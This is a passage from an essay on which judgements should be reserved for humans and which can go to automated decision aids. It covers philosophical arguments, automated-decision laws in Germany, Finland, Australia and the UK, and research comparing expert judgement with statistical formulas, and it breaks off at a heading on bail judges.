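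Joris Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, gives the example of a robot that reminds an elderly man to take his medicine. If he refuses, whether the robot should tell his family depends on, among other things, whether he is thinking clearly and whether his relatives are overbearing. A designer could tell the robot to contact only relatives who are "appropriately concerned", but would then need rules for appropriate concern. Those rules would be hard to write because people show concern in countless ways, including what they say, their tone of voice and how often they visit. Anyone who tried to write rules for what a family can bear would face the same difficulty.

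If the second step is right, it counts against rigid rules whether people or machines apply them. Graff mentions the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019, mostly because of innocent administrative errors. Several politicians and journalists partly blamed officials' reliance on checklists and algorithms, which left them too little freedom to consider individual circumstances. Replacing the algorithms with more checklists would not have helped, because officials would still have lacked that freedom.

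The first step is weaker, because a machine that learns from examples needs no written list of principles. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) argues that deep learning's success suggests that implicit specifications suit human morality better than hard rules do. Dancy himself suggested that neural networks, which learn patterns by adjusting many numerical connections, might offer a way to learn morality without principles. Graff describes an experiment in which Marcello Guarini trained a network on 60 students' moral intuitions about a set of cases, and the network then judged new cases with some accuracy.

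Developers of current systems also rely on more than rules. Anthropic favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures" in the document that sets out how it wants its model Claude to behave (quoted by the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre).

Graff replies that a network can learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Suppose the man must avoid gluten, and the robot learns to step in when he orders bread. A person would understand that the aim is to protect his health. The robot may have learned only to react to things that look like bread, and would then stop him from buying a new gluten-free loaf. Graff argues that more training examples would help less here than in image recognition, because moral situations involve shared memories that are hard to put in a dataset, and because society keeps changing.

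Graff adds that people can explain a moral mistake to each other and check whether the explanation was understood, whereas they can only retrain a network on further examples. This point is now out of date, because anyone can tell a language model why its answer was wrong, ask it to imagine the patient's point of view and read its reply. A good reply does not guarantee a good decision next time, but the same is true of people. Graff accepts that a learning system could in principle do the right thing as often as good people do, but he doubts that anyone could reliably predict this in advance. This doubt is about the system's ability and the evidence for it, so better evidence about current models could remove it.

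Purves and his colleagues think their argument will always hold, because they believe no computer could ever have what moral judgement requires. Danaher thinks both of its premises are too uncertain to show that it will always hold, and notes that claims about what AI can never do tend to be disproved.

Danaher also illustrates a different objection, which Purves and his colleagues had already discussed. In his example, a soldier with sound moral judgement misreads the battlefield and picks a wrong target 20% of the time, while a machine with no moral judgement picks a wrong one 5% of the time, which raises the question of whether an army should prefer the soldier. Purves and his colleagues concede some of the objection's force, but answer that the machine would not be acting for the right reasons, which they think the ethics of war requires. They call this a strong reason against such weapons,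 but one that fewer mistakes could outweigh. It is a much weaker reason in a cockpit, since few passengers would prefer a well-meaning pilot who crashed to software that landed the plane safely.

For a decision aid, the argument from codification is therefore another reason to let the operator add factors the designers did not foresee, but it does not support a ban.

### Options that no single scale can rank

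Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, begins with choices in which each option is better in some respects but neither is better overall, such as the choice between a career in law and one in graphic design. In *Human in the Loop!*, she calls such options *on a par*. People can compare them, but they are not equally good. She distinguishes this from incomparability, where no comparison is possible.

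The options need not be equal for the choice to be hard. Suppose someone is torn between the two careers and then learns that the law job pays 1% more. If the careers had been exactly equal, the extra pay would make law the better choice, yet most people would still be torn.

No formula that gives each option a single score can represent this. Write $L$ for the law career, $L^+$ for the same career with slightly better pay and $D$ for design. The better-paid law career beats the original, while neither version is better or worse than design. A formula can express "neither better nor worse" only by giving equal scores, so it would need

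$$S(L^+) > S(L), \qquad S(L) = S(D), \qquad S(L^+) = S(D)$$

These three statements cannot all be true. The formula must rank design above or below at least one version of the law career, although Chang thinks neither is better. She put the underlying objection more simply in the New Statesman (2021), writing that AI treats values as if they were quantities like length or weight, but there is "no meterstick of human values".

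Her argument about machines can be set out in four steps:

1. Some choices between values are choices between options on a par.
2. Software that scores options must either rank these or treat them as equal, and both are mistakes.
3. What settles such a choice well is a commitment, which only a person can make.
4. So software should recognise these choices and hand them to people.

*Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, describes forcing a ranking on options that are on a par as a distortion of value. Treating them as equal would allow the software to toss a coin. Chang thinks a coin toss is permissible when options are truly incomparable or when the chooser is uncertain which is better, but never when they are on a par.

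The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* explains the third step with an example about love. Harry may be on a par with Tom and Dick, but committing to him makes him the best person for you to spend your life with. People can also drift into a relationship without committing. According to Cherwell, Chang believes that no machine, however sophisticated, can make this kind of commitment for us.

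Chang thinks a ban on machines that decide for people is unrealistic, and she would rather make such machines safe. She proposes letting software make the easy choices and return the hard ones to people.

Chang rejects two explanations a critic might give for why people feel torn: that they simply don't know which option is better, and that "better" is too vague to settle the matter. A designer can often leave this dispute open, because people who don't know what they want may also prefer being asked a question to being given a ranking.

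A more practical difficulty is getting software to recognise a hard choice. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built on multi-objective optimisation, which pursues several goals at once, are structurally unable to identify options that their goals cannot rank. Flagging every pair in which neither option wins on all criteria would include easy choices, such as the one between a nearer airport and one a minute further away with 15 knots less crosswind, which few pilots would find hard. Chang told Cherwell that a fix is possible but will be expensive. This part of her argument is about what software can do, so it may stop holding as software improves.

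Wang also argues that putting a person in the loop is not enough in many settings, and a cockpit after an engine failure is probably one of them. Chang's argument supports returning a hard choice to whoever has the standing to make it, who may not be the operator. Her examples are mostly about people making choices about their own lives, whereas operators often decide for others. A loan officer, for instance, cannot commit an applicant's family to a year of hardship, though the applicant cannot commit the bank's money either.

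An institution with that standing can also commit itself in advance. For example, a bank's board could resolve not to make loans whose repayments would take more than a third of a household's income, and software could apply that rule to every applicant. Loan officers would still need a way to refer cases the board had not foreseen, for the reason McDowell gave. The lasting part of Chang's argument is therefore about who makes the commitment, and it allows software to carry the commitment out.

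### A decision that someone can answer for

The remaining arguments concern what people owe to those affected by a decision. One is about blame:

1. When a decision wrongs someone, there should be a person they can hold responsible.
2. Nobody can hold a computer responsible, because it is not a moral agent.
3. So a computer should not make such decisions.

The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* defends the second step by treating blame as an attitude, such as resentment, that makes sense only towards certain kinds of agents. You can reasonably resent a person who punches you, but not a cat that bites you. According to the American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA (2023), an applicant refused by a computer may receive no reasons, cannot challenge the computer directly, and may not know whom to petition.

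The conclusion doesn't follow if a person can answer for what the computer does. Moor agreed that computers are not morally or legally responsible. He concluded that the people who use them have a continuing duty to ask how competent the computer is and why it should decide instead of a person, but feared that economic pressure would discourage them from asking. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, Johnson objects to discussions that focus on algorithms and their opacity, and treats accountability as a social practice. On that view, a bank could make an automated refusal accountable by giving a named officer the duty to explain it and the power to reverse it.

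The person held responsible must have real power over the decision. Susienka quotes a 2019 Council of Europe study in which Karen Yeung warned of "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for a system they only partly control. An officer who must sign 300 refusals a day could easily become one. The argument from blame is a lasting reason to have someone in charge, but it doesn't require that person to assess every criterion.

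Susienka's own argument goes deeper, because it applies even when the computer makes no mistakes:

1. People are entitled to *recognition respect*, the respect due to anyone simply as a human moral agent.
2. In a decision that will change someone's life, this respect requires a moral agent to understand what is at stake for that person and to take responsibility for the decision.
3. AI cannot do this.
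4. So leaving the decision to AI fails to respect the person, even if human experts would have decided the same way.

She has in mind decision-makers who already have duties to the person, such as a doctor towards a patient or a judge towards a defendant. She also thinks the decision-makers lose something. A judge who must personally send people to prison has a reason to keep asking whether the sentencing laws are just, but may lose that habit if they only read out a result.

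A mistaken decision also wrongs the person it affects. If Danaher's invented error rates applied to 1,000 patients who need a treatment, doctors would wrongly refuse it to 200 of them and the software to 50, so insisting on doctors would deprive 150 more people of treatment. It would be hard to tell those 150 that the doctors' attention had made up for it. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, for example where the alternative is a long delay. She also would not stop people from choosing an AI judge, which might appeal to someone whom biased courts have treated badly. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that public debate should settle which ones. If the right belongs to the person affected, that person should presumably be able to waive it.

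Susienka overstates part of her case when she objects to being judged on the basis of people who share her postcode and says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. A lender who knows that 90 of 100 similar applicants repaid knows something about the next one, and human experts also generalise from earlier cases. Her objection could still support a narrower demand, that somebody with the power to act should listen when applicants present facts that the statistics leave out.

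A human decision does not guarantee recognition either, since an official who spends two minutes on a file may barely notice whose life it describes. A fair comparison is between the software and the officials an agency actually employs, with the time they have. If the software took over reading bank statements, those officials might have more time to talk to applicants.

Recognition also matters more in some decisions than in others. Passengers on a diverted flight mainly want to land safely, and choosing an airport involves no judgement of them. This argument therefore gives C8 little support, although she can still appeal to her responsibility for the flight. But refusing a family a loan because they could not afford the repayments is a judgement about that family. On Susienka's view, a loan officer who merely reports the computer's conclusion has not taken responsibility for it. To take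 responsibility, the officer would have to know which facts and weights produced the refusal, hear what the family says about them, and be free to decide otherwise.

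## Judgements that the law reserves for a person

Susienka left it to public debate to settle which decisions people have a right to receive from a human. Several legislatures have already set rules on this for their own officials, and some resemble pilot C8's distinction between facts anyone can look up and matters someone has to judge. But the statutes' legal terms match hard facts and soft factors only roughly. An agency that misreads those terms can make unlawful decisions even when its software is accurate.

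### Discretion and the margin of assessment

Many legal rules have the form "if this condition holds, the authority does that". Officials may need judgement for either half.

*Discretion* is a legal power to choose between several lawful outcomes, so it belongs to the second half. Suppose an owner has built a garage without permission, and a statute provides that the authority "may" order its removal. Even if nobody disputes the facts, the official can lawfully have the garage torn down or let it stand, perhaps because it bothers no one.

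A *margin of assessment* belongs to the first half. It exists when a statute uses a vague term and the courts let the authority decide, within limits, whether the term fits the case. Suppose candidates pass a state examination if their essays are "satisfactory". The examiners have no choice about the consequence, since they must pass any candidate whose essay is satisfactory. But two competent examiners may disagree about an essay, and a court will normally not overturn their mark if they followed the procedure and got the facts right.

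Only some vague terms come with such a margin. Courts often decide for themselves whether an official applied a term correctly. In those cases there is only one right answer in law, although finding it may take just as much judgement.

Some countries treat the two ideas together. In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) drafts the government's bills. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) contrasts decisions based on objective criteria with those that need judgement. Its examples of judgement include the discretion to begin an investigation and the assessment of whether someone is a "fit and proper person".

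### Germany: no full automation where the law leaves a choice

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and there is neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The legislature must first select the procedure for automation, so an agency cannot automate one just because it looks simple.

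Agencies have made little use of the section. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, give only a few practical examples, such as broadcasting fee notices and motor vehicle registration. If an agency automates a decision without the necessary legal basis, the decision is usually unlawful but not void. If the decision also required discretion, the flaw is more serious because nobody made the choice the law called for, and the decision may be void.

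One criticism of section 35a concerns vague terms that leave an authority no margin of assessment. A statute may make a decision depend on a "prevailing public interest", and German courts review in full whether an authority applied that term correctly. The authority then has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, so on a literal reading a legislature could let a computer apply the term. But the fixed, step-by-step programs that German agencies mostly use cannot weigh public interests. Some scholars therefore read section 35a as ruling out automation for such terms too, although Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer point out that the section's legislative history does not support this reading.

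The German test is awkward to use for sorting criteria because it depends on whether the authority or the court makes the final decision, which is a poor guide to how hard the judgement is.

The section can also block automation where little judgement is left. A statute may give an official discretion even though the circumstances allow only one lawful outcome, and scholars think automation may be lawful in such cases. Internal guidelines are a borderline case. Suppose the building authority decides always to order the removal of unauthorised garages within two metres of a road. A computer could apply that guideline, but the statute still uses the word "may", and an owner with an unusual case could ask the authority to depart from the guideline.

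Critics who want a more flexible rule can point to others already in force. The German tax and social welfare codes allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer consider this wording more adaptable because its meaning can change as technology improves. Bavaria went further in 2022 and left out the restrictions of section 35a. Its authorities must instead check their decision-making algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and offer people non-digital advice and hearings.

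Another difficulty with the flexible wording is that somebody has to notice that a case is unusual. Tax offices find such cases in three ways. Risk-management software picks out anomalous returns by confidential criteria, staff check others at random, and taxpayers can use a special section of the return to ask for a person. The other two codes require authorities to consider relevant facts that an automated procedure would miss, but do not specify how someone should get those facts to an official.

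Section 35a restricts only full automation. German law places few limits on software that merely recommends an outcome, although Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may accept the recommendation uncritically and stop using their discretion.

### Finland: sending the unusual file to an employee

Since 2023, Finland has allowed automated decisions if the matter needs no case-by-case consideration or if a human has already assessed the points that need it, according to the Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making*. The second condition makes the Finnish rule more flexible than section 35a, because it lets an agency divide the criteria in a single decision between a person and a computer. For example, an employee might judge whether someone's reasons are good enough and leave the computer to work out the dates and issue the decision.

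The Legal Register Centre is the Finnish agency that collects fines, and people who cannot pay on time may ask it for more time. Its *Decisions on the use of automation* lists the conditions that must all hold before a computer may decide such a request. The right-hand column below gives invented examples of requests that fail these conditions.

| The computer may decide if | An employee decides if, for example |
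|---|---|
| The request concerns a fine, a traffic penalty fee or a victim surcharge | The person wants more time for some other payment |
| The applicant is a natural person | A company applies |
| The applicant uses the online service | The applicant sends a letter |
| The delivery address is in Finland | The applicant has moved to Sweden |
| The reason is illness, unemployment or a poor financial situation | The only reason given is a divorce |
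| The penalty is final or enforceable | The penalty is not yet either |
| The extension is for at most one year | The applicant asks for 14 months |
| The penalty will not expire during the proposed period | It expires in eight months and the applicant asks for ten |
| The applicant has complied with any earlier payment decisions | The applicant missed a payment under an earlier decision |
| The applicant has sent only one such request that day | The applicant sends a corrected request an hour later |

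Several of these conditions have little to do with judgement. A foreign address or a second request on the same day probably just makes the file harder to process. Other conditions protect the state, which can no longer collect a penalty once it expires.

The conditions about the reason for the extension and its length involve values. A poor financial situation is a soft factor, but the published list sets no level of hardship. The applicant only has to rely on one of three accepted reasons and ask for no more than a year. The agency has decided in advance that, within those limits, no employee needs to compare one applicant's illness with another's unemployment.

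The one-year limit also differs from an income limit in a benefits system because it determines who reviews a request and leaves the outcome open. If a Finnish applicant asks for 14 months, an employee reviews the request and may find it reasonable. The South African grant rules, by contrast, treated applicants above the income limit as ineligible.

This design is easier to defend because the stakes are low. If the computer wrongly grants six months, the state gets its money later. If it wrongly refuses, the applicant can ask for an administrative review. The agency tells people when a computer has decided their case. For each use of automation, it publishes a separate decision explaining the grounds and the applicable laws. A request for emergency housing would be harder to handle this way, because a family could lose its home before anyone reviewed the refusal.

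### Australia: Robodebt and the bill that followed

Australia's debate began with an error about a hard fact. From 2016 to 2019, a scheme known as Robodebt calculated debts that welfare recipients supposedly owed the government. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. Her average income over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 over the 13 fortnights on benefits.

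The Robodebt scheme affected more than 400,000 people, according to Chaney's *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026). A royal commission found in July 2023 that the scheme had been unlawful, and recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The government accepted both recommendations, but Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, told the House that it had carried out neither (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*, 2026).

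Kate Chaney MP introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) presents it as a single standard for the whole government. According to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a parliamentary tracking site, the bill would prohibit unlawful automation and generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with specified exceptions. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating, explain decisions to the people affected, and let a human override high-risk systems. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, could audit them.

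The ban on automating discretion would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because averaging income is arithmetic and involves no discretion. The duties to assess risks and explain decisions would have been more likely to do so. Anyone explaining the A$13,000 debt in the example would have had to say in which fortnights the woman earned the money.

The ban fits a more recent dispute much better. Since November 2025, human assessors have interviewed older Australians who need care and entered the results into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which determines their level of funding. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had declined received a lower classification that the assessors could not override. A Senate inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review. The government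 has since allowed corrections, but Chaney objects that these apply only when a result is "clearly incorrect". That is a demanding test for a soft factor, since an assessor may think a result is too low without being able to show that it is clearly wrong.

In addition to human override, Chaney's March policy paper proposed that agencies publish, with few exceptions, how each system works, including its weights and the results of tests done before its introduction. This would let outsiders see how heavily a tool weights one need against another.

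The government went back and forth on which judgements to reserve for a person in its reform of the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. The bill originally allowed computers to make "evaluative determinations", which covered exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. In a 2026 article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), Edward Santow and Sarah Sacher argued that this went far beyond the routine claims the government said it had in mind. A computer could have decided what support a person needs, and automated decisions would no longer have had the usual internal review by a more senior officer.

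In July the government agreed to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The reform became law on 20 August. *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026), a guide from the advocacy group People with Disability Australia, sets out the government's account of the final version, under which automated systems may decide only on clear and objective rules, matters that need judgement must go to a human, and participants keep their review rights. The government now describes a boundary close to Chaney's, at least for this scheme, but it has yet to settle how some of the systems will work.

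The government, however, is unlikely to support her bill because it is developing its own safeguards, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). In July it tasked the Attorney-General with preparing a framework for federal agencies, and her department is still consulting. Even if Chaney's bill passed, a later parliament could pass a statute that lets a computer exercise some discretion, as the first version of the disability bill would have done.

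### The United Kingdom: was a person involved?

Under British data protection law, the safeguards for automated decisions depend on how much a person took part, not on whether the decision needed judgement. Article 22C of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, covers significant decisions based on personal data and made solely by automated processing. People affected by such a decision have the right to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

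Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that the reform introducing these safeguards also removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. The right remains only for decisions that use "special category" data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

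Two people can receive the same refusal based on the same score, one from a computer alone and the other from an official who has read the computer's recommendation and given it real thought. Only the first person has the four rights in Article 22C. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, looks for a safeguard for the second in a much older part of the law.

The safeguard comes from a dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensive schools. A newly elected council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils in the short time before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary concluded that the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

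In 1976 the House of Lords examined whether that order was lawful. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question, which was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, and whether he had taken reasonable steps to find out what he needed to know to answer it. Lawyers call the obligation to take such steps the *Tameside duty*. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

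Huq argues that the duty extends to officials who rely on AI advice. If a recommendation materially influences a decision, officials need to know something about the system as well as the case. Suppose a housing officer sees that software has given a family low priority. The officer would inquire into the case by asking the family about damp in the flat, and into the system by asking whether anyone has tested the software on families with a disabled child. How much the officer must ask would depend on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the score.

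Courts have kept the duty narrow. They mainly let the authority choose its own inquiries. A claimant must show that the missing information is so central that the decision is irrational without it, not just that another inquiry would have been sensible. Huq cites the legal scholar Paul Craig, who doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests more searching review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard is adequate because what an official needs to know depends on the circumstances. When an authority relies heavily on a score, the score's reliability may become central.

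The argument is plausible, but it may require little of authorities in practice. An authority that had tested its software properly and told officials about the main weaknesses would probably satisfy a court, even if a particular officer never thought about them. The argument also applies only to public authorities, so it would not help an applicant refused by a bank.

But it does connect human involvement with the type of decision. In 2019 the Court of Appeal reaffirmed that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is that the authority has the relevant information. On Huq's view, officials would therefore need to know most about their software when making decisions that German law would not let the software make alone.

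### Armed force: weighing civilian harm against military advantage

The laws of war require one of the hardest value judgements that a decision aid could take over. The rule of *proportionality* in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Software can help with part of this judgement by estimating how many civilians might die, given a building, a weapon and a time of day. The military advantage depends much more on context. Destroying a bridge may matter a great deal while enemy tanks are approaching and hardly at all after they have crossed, and no measurement shows how many civilian deaths its destruction would justify.

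The usual argument for leaving these judgements to a person rests partly on this difficulty and partly on responsibility. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the law places these duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that those people cannot transfer the duties to a machine.

The contrary view is that a commander can meet the duty in advance. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued along these lines in *Out of the Loop* (2013). A commander might decide that destroying a certain type of target justifies a risk to at most two civilians, and set the weapon to hold fire if it estimates that more would be at risk.

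This answers the objection about responsibility quite well, provided that the commander understands how the weapon makes its estimates. It answers the objection about context less well. Much of the disagreement is about how long a human judgement stays valid. If the tanks cross the bridge an hour after launch, the advantage that justified the limit of two deaths no longer exists. A limit set minutes before an attack on one known target is therefore easier to defend than one that governs a week of patrols over a city.

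International negotiators have not settled whether a human must do the weighing, or how soon before an attack it must be done. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reported that experts have two years to draft a text, but that governments left open whether it will be binding.

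### Rules about criteria and rules about human involvement

A rule based on the type of criterion has a practical advantage, because lawyers can apply it before anyone builds the system. If the statute uses the word "may", they know that somebody has to make a choice. People affected by a decision can also check the statute's wording, without finding out how the office reached the decision.

But such a rule also gives agencies a reason to get rid of the judgement. In Germany, an authority that may reduce a charge in cases of hardship cannot fully automate the decision. The authority can do so if the legislature replaces "hardship" with an income below a certain figure. Examinations show what may be lost. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that computers can mark examinations without human help if the questions are multiple-choice. When such questions replace an essay, nobody has to judge whether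 the essay is satisfactory, but candidates no longer get to write one.

Santow and Sacher saw something similar in the disability bill, which first narrowed the aspects of a person's life that the agency could consider and then allowed computers to decide. A decision looks more suitable for automation when there are fewer circumstances to consider, even though the people it affects still differ as much as before.

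Fixed rules are quick to apply and treat people with the same recorded facts in the same way, so a legislature may reasonably prefer them to discretion. The danger is greater when an agency replaces discretion with fixed rules through internal guidelines or software settings while the statute still requires individual consideration. OPC warns drafters that a system may inflexibly apply predetermined criteria to decisions that someone should make on their merits, which lawyers call *fettering* a discretion.

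A rule based on whether a person is involved avoids that incentive, because rewriting the criteria does not put a person back into the process. It can also cover decisions that apply objective-looking rules to bad data. Many people seem to want this protection. In Chaney's survey of 761 people in her constituency, nearly 85% wanted human oversight of every automated decision, and the rest wanted it only for complex ones.

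Its weakness is that a signature may satisfy it. An official who approves 300 recommendations in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each. "Meaningful" involvement should require more, but the term is vague, and reviewers rarely depart from a score anyway. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) points out that AI could be the ultimate tool for giving overworked officials recommendations to rubber-stamp, and that generative AI can also supply the reasons. Well-written reasons would then be poor evidence that the official had thought about the case.

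Naming a responsible official does not solve this problem either. Under OPC's guidance, Australian statutes that authorise automated decisions should nominate a person with ultimate responsibility, usually by treating the computer's decision as that person's own. People then know who is accountable, but the nominated minister or agency head may never see the file.

In a case about Schufa, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score itself counts as an automated decision when it significantly determines a bank's refusal of a loan, even though the bank makes the final decision. This makes it harder for a lender to escape the rules by adding an employee at the end of the process. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report the objection that it also makes the law less certain, because an applicant may find it difficult to prove how much influence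 a score had.

Designers can make that easier to prove. Where the law calls for judgement, the case file can record which points the official assessed, what the official knew about the aid's weaknesses, and which facts from the applicant the aid had not used. The housing officer, for example, might note the damp flat and why it did or did not change the family's priority. An official could still write such a note without thinking, but a reviewer could check it against what the family had said.

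## Testing whether people judge soft factors better than a formula

Leaving a judgement to officials does not ensure that they judge well. Since the 1940s, psychologists have compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, and the formulas have usually been at least as accurate. Anyone who wants to leave soft factors to people needs to address this evidence.

### Experts against formulas

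In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what a person will do. An expert can study the information, perhaps discuss it with colleagues, and form an opinion, or a clerk can put the information into a fixed formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods, for instance to predict which prisoners would stay out of jail on parole. The formula was at least as accurate as the expert in every study.

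In one of these studies, counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted new students' grades after interviewing them and reading their files. A clerk using only each student's school rank and aptitude test score predicted the grades at least as well. Jack Sawyer's 1966 review included more cases in which the experts had information from interviews and the formula did not, and he still found no evidence that the experts predicted better.

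The best-known summary, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts did substantially better in only a few. Experts did worse relative to formulas when the data included an interview. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies and found that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate than mental health practitioners.

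The formulas' average advantage of 10% is modest, and many of the comparisons ended in a near tie. But when the two are about equally accurate, the formula is preferable because it is cheaper and gives the same answer every time. Most of the formulas were simple weighted sums, so modern software could presumably do better.

There is less evidence about some soft factors than about others. Every study needed an outcome that somebody could check later (Moor's clear standard), so none shows that a formula is better than people at judging how much hardship is too much. The studies also tested how well people combine information, and people may still be needed to collect it. A loan officer may be the only person who can learn that an applicant starts a new job on Monday, even if a formula should then determine how much the job counts.

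### The broken leg

Meehl himself allowed an exception. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's age and habits that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick to the formula. It leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to matter in the data, but this one makes it very unlikely that he will go.

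This is the best argument for letting operators override an aid, but it is easy to abuse because almost any detail about a person can seem like a broken leg. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote in 1989 that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" (quoted on the website CogSci Summaries). They concluded that experts would be more accurate overall if they always followed the formula, even though they would miss the real broken legs.

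One reason is that few facts are as informative as they seem. Suppose a bank accepts a default risk of up to 12%, and the score puts an applicant's risk at 25%. An officer then learns something encouraging about her. Bayes' rule gives the new odds of default:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{fact} \mid \text{default})}{P(\text{fact} \mid \text{repayment})}$$

The old odds of default are 25 to 75, or 0.33, and they have to fall to 12 to 88, or 0.14, to reach the bank's limit. So the fact must be about 2.4 times as common among similar applicants who repay as among those who default. A signed contract for a better-paid job may well meet that standard, but a confident manner in the interview probably does not, because people who later default can be confident too.

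People also count the same fact twice. A loan officer who hears about an applicant's money troubles may hold them against her, even though the missed payments they caused have already worsened her score. Officers also get little feedback on their mistakes, because they don't find out when someone they refused would have repaid.

### Comparing overrides with marginal approvals

A bank can check whether its officers find real reasons to override the score by comparing the people they approved despite a failing score with the people whose scores barely passed.

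Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and the bank's scoring software refuses the 200 with the worst scores. Officers interview those 200 and approve 50, of whom 5 (10%) default. Among the applicants the software only just approved, 12% default.

The officers' 50 borrowers defaulted slightly less often than the marginal ones, although all 50 had worse scores. If the bank is willing to lend to the marginal applicants, it should be willing to lend to these borrowers too. The default rate among all 800 automatic approvals would be the wrong benchmark. It might be only 4%, because most of those applicants scored well above the cutoff, and even good overrides would look reckless by comparison.

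Now suppose that 15 of the 50 default, or 30%. Fifty marginal loans would have produced about 6 defaults, so the officers' choices led to 9 more. If the bank had wanted to make 50 extra loans, it could have relaxed the cut-off slightly and skipped the interviews. (This assumes that the risk rises only gradually below the cut-off.)

The bank can be much surer of the bad result than of the good one. If the overrides were as risky as marginal approvals, 50 loans would produce 5 or fewer defaults about 44% of the time, but 15 or more less than 0.1% of the time. The bank would need roughly 1,000 overrides, or 20,000 applications at this pace, to tell a true default rate of 10% from one of 12% with reasonable confidence. A small lender may never collect enough cases to show that its officers' overrides help a little, but it can find out fairly quickly if they do a lot of harm.

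Before it looks at the results, the bank should also decide how close to the cut-off an applicant must be to count as marginal. It should follow both groups for the same length of time. If officers tend to approve smaller loans than the software does, the bank should compare loans of similar size.

The way the bank runs the test may change what officers do. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) makes this point about court experiments, including a randomised trial of risk scores in Dane County, Wisconsin. The paper models judges whose response to a score depends on the experiment's design. Likewise, an officer who knows that someone is counting overrides may make fewer than usual and save them for the clearest cases.

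### The outcomes nobody sees

The bank now knows what happened to 850 loans, but not whether the 150 applicants it still refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the *selective-labels problem*. It arises when a decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

In the version with 5 defaults, the default rate among all 200 applicants could be anywhere from 2.5%, if the other 150 would all have repaid, to 77.5%, if none would have. The same visible result can therefore mean quite different things about the officers.

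| Defaults among the 50 approved | Rate at which the other 150 would have defaulted | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (10%) | 10% | The officers chose no better than a lottery, and the score was too strict |
| 5 (10%) | 40% | The officers chose well |
| 15 (30%) | 30% | The officers chose no better than a lottery, and approved too many |
| 15 (30%) | 50% | The officers could tell better applicants from worse, but approved too many |

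The comparison with marginal approvals therefore shows whether the extra loans were worth making, but not whether the officers have any skill at choosing between applicants. It also cannot test cases where an officer overrides a good score and refuses the loan, because there is then no repayment record to show whether the refusal was wrong.

The most direct remedy is to approve a few of the refused applicants at random. A bank could make small loans to 30 of the 150 and accept the losses in exchange for the information. A court can hardly do the same with defendants it considers dangerous. But if cases are assigned to decision-makers more or less at random, researchers can compare the decision-makers instead. A lenient judge releases many of the defendants a strict judge would have detained, so researchers can see how such defendants behave.

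### Bail judges

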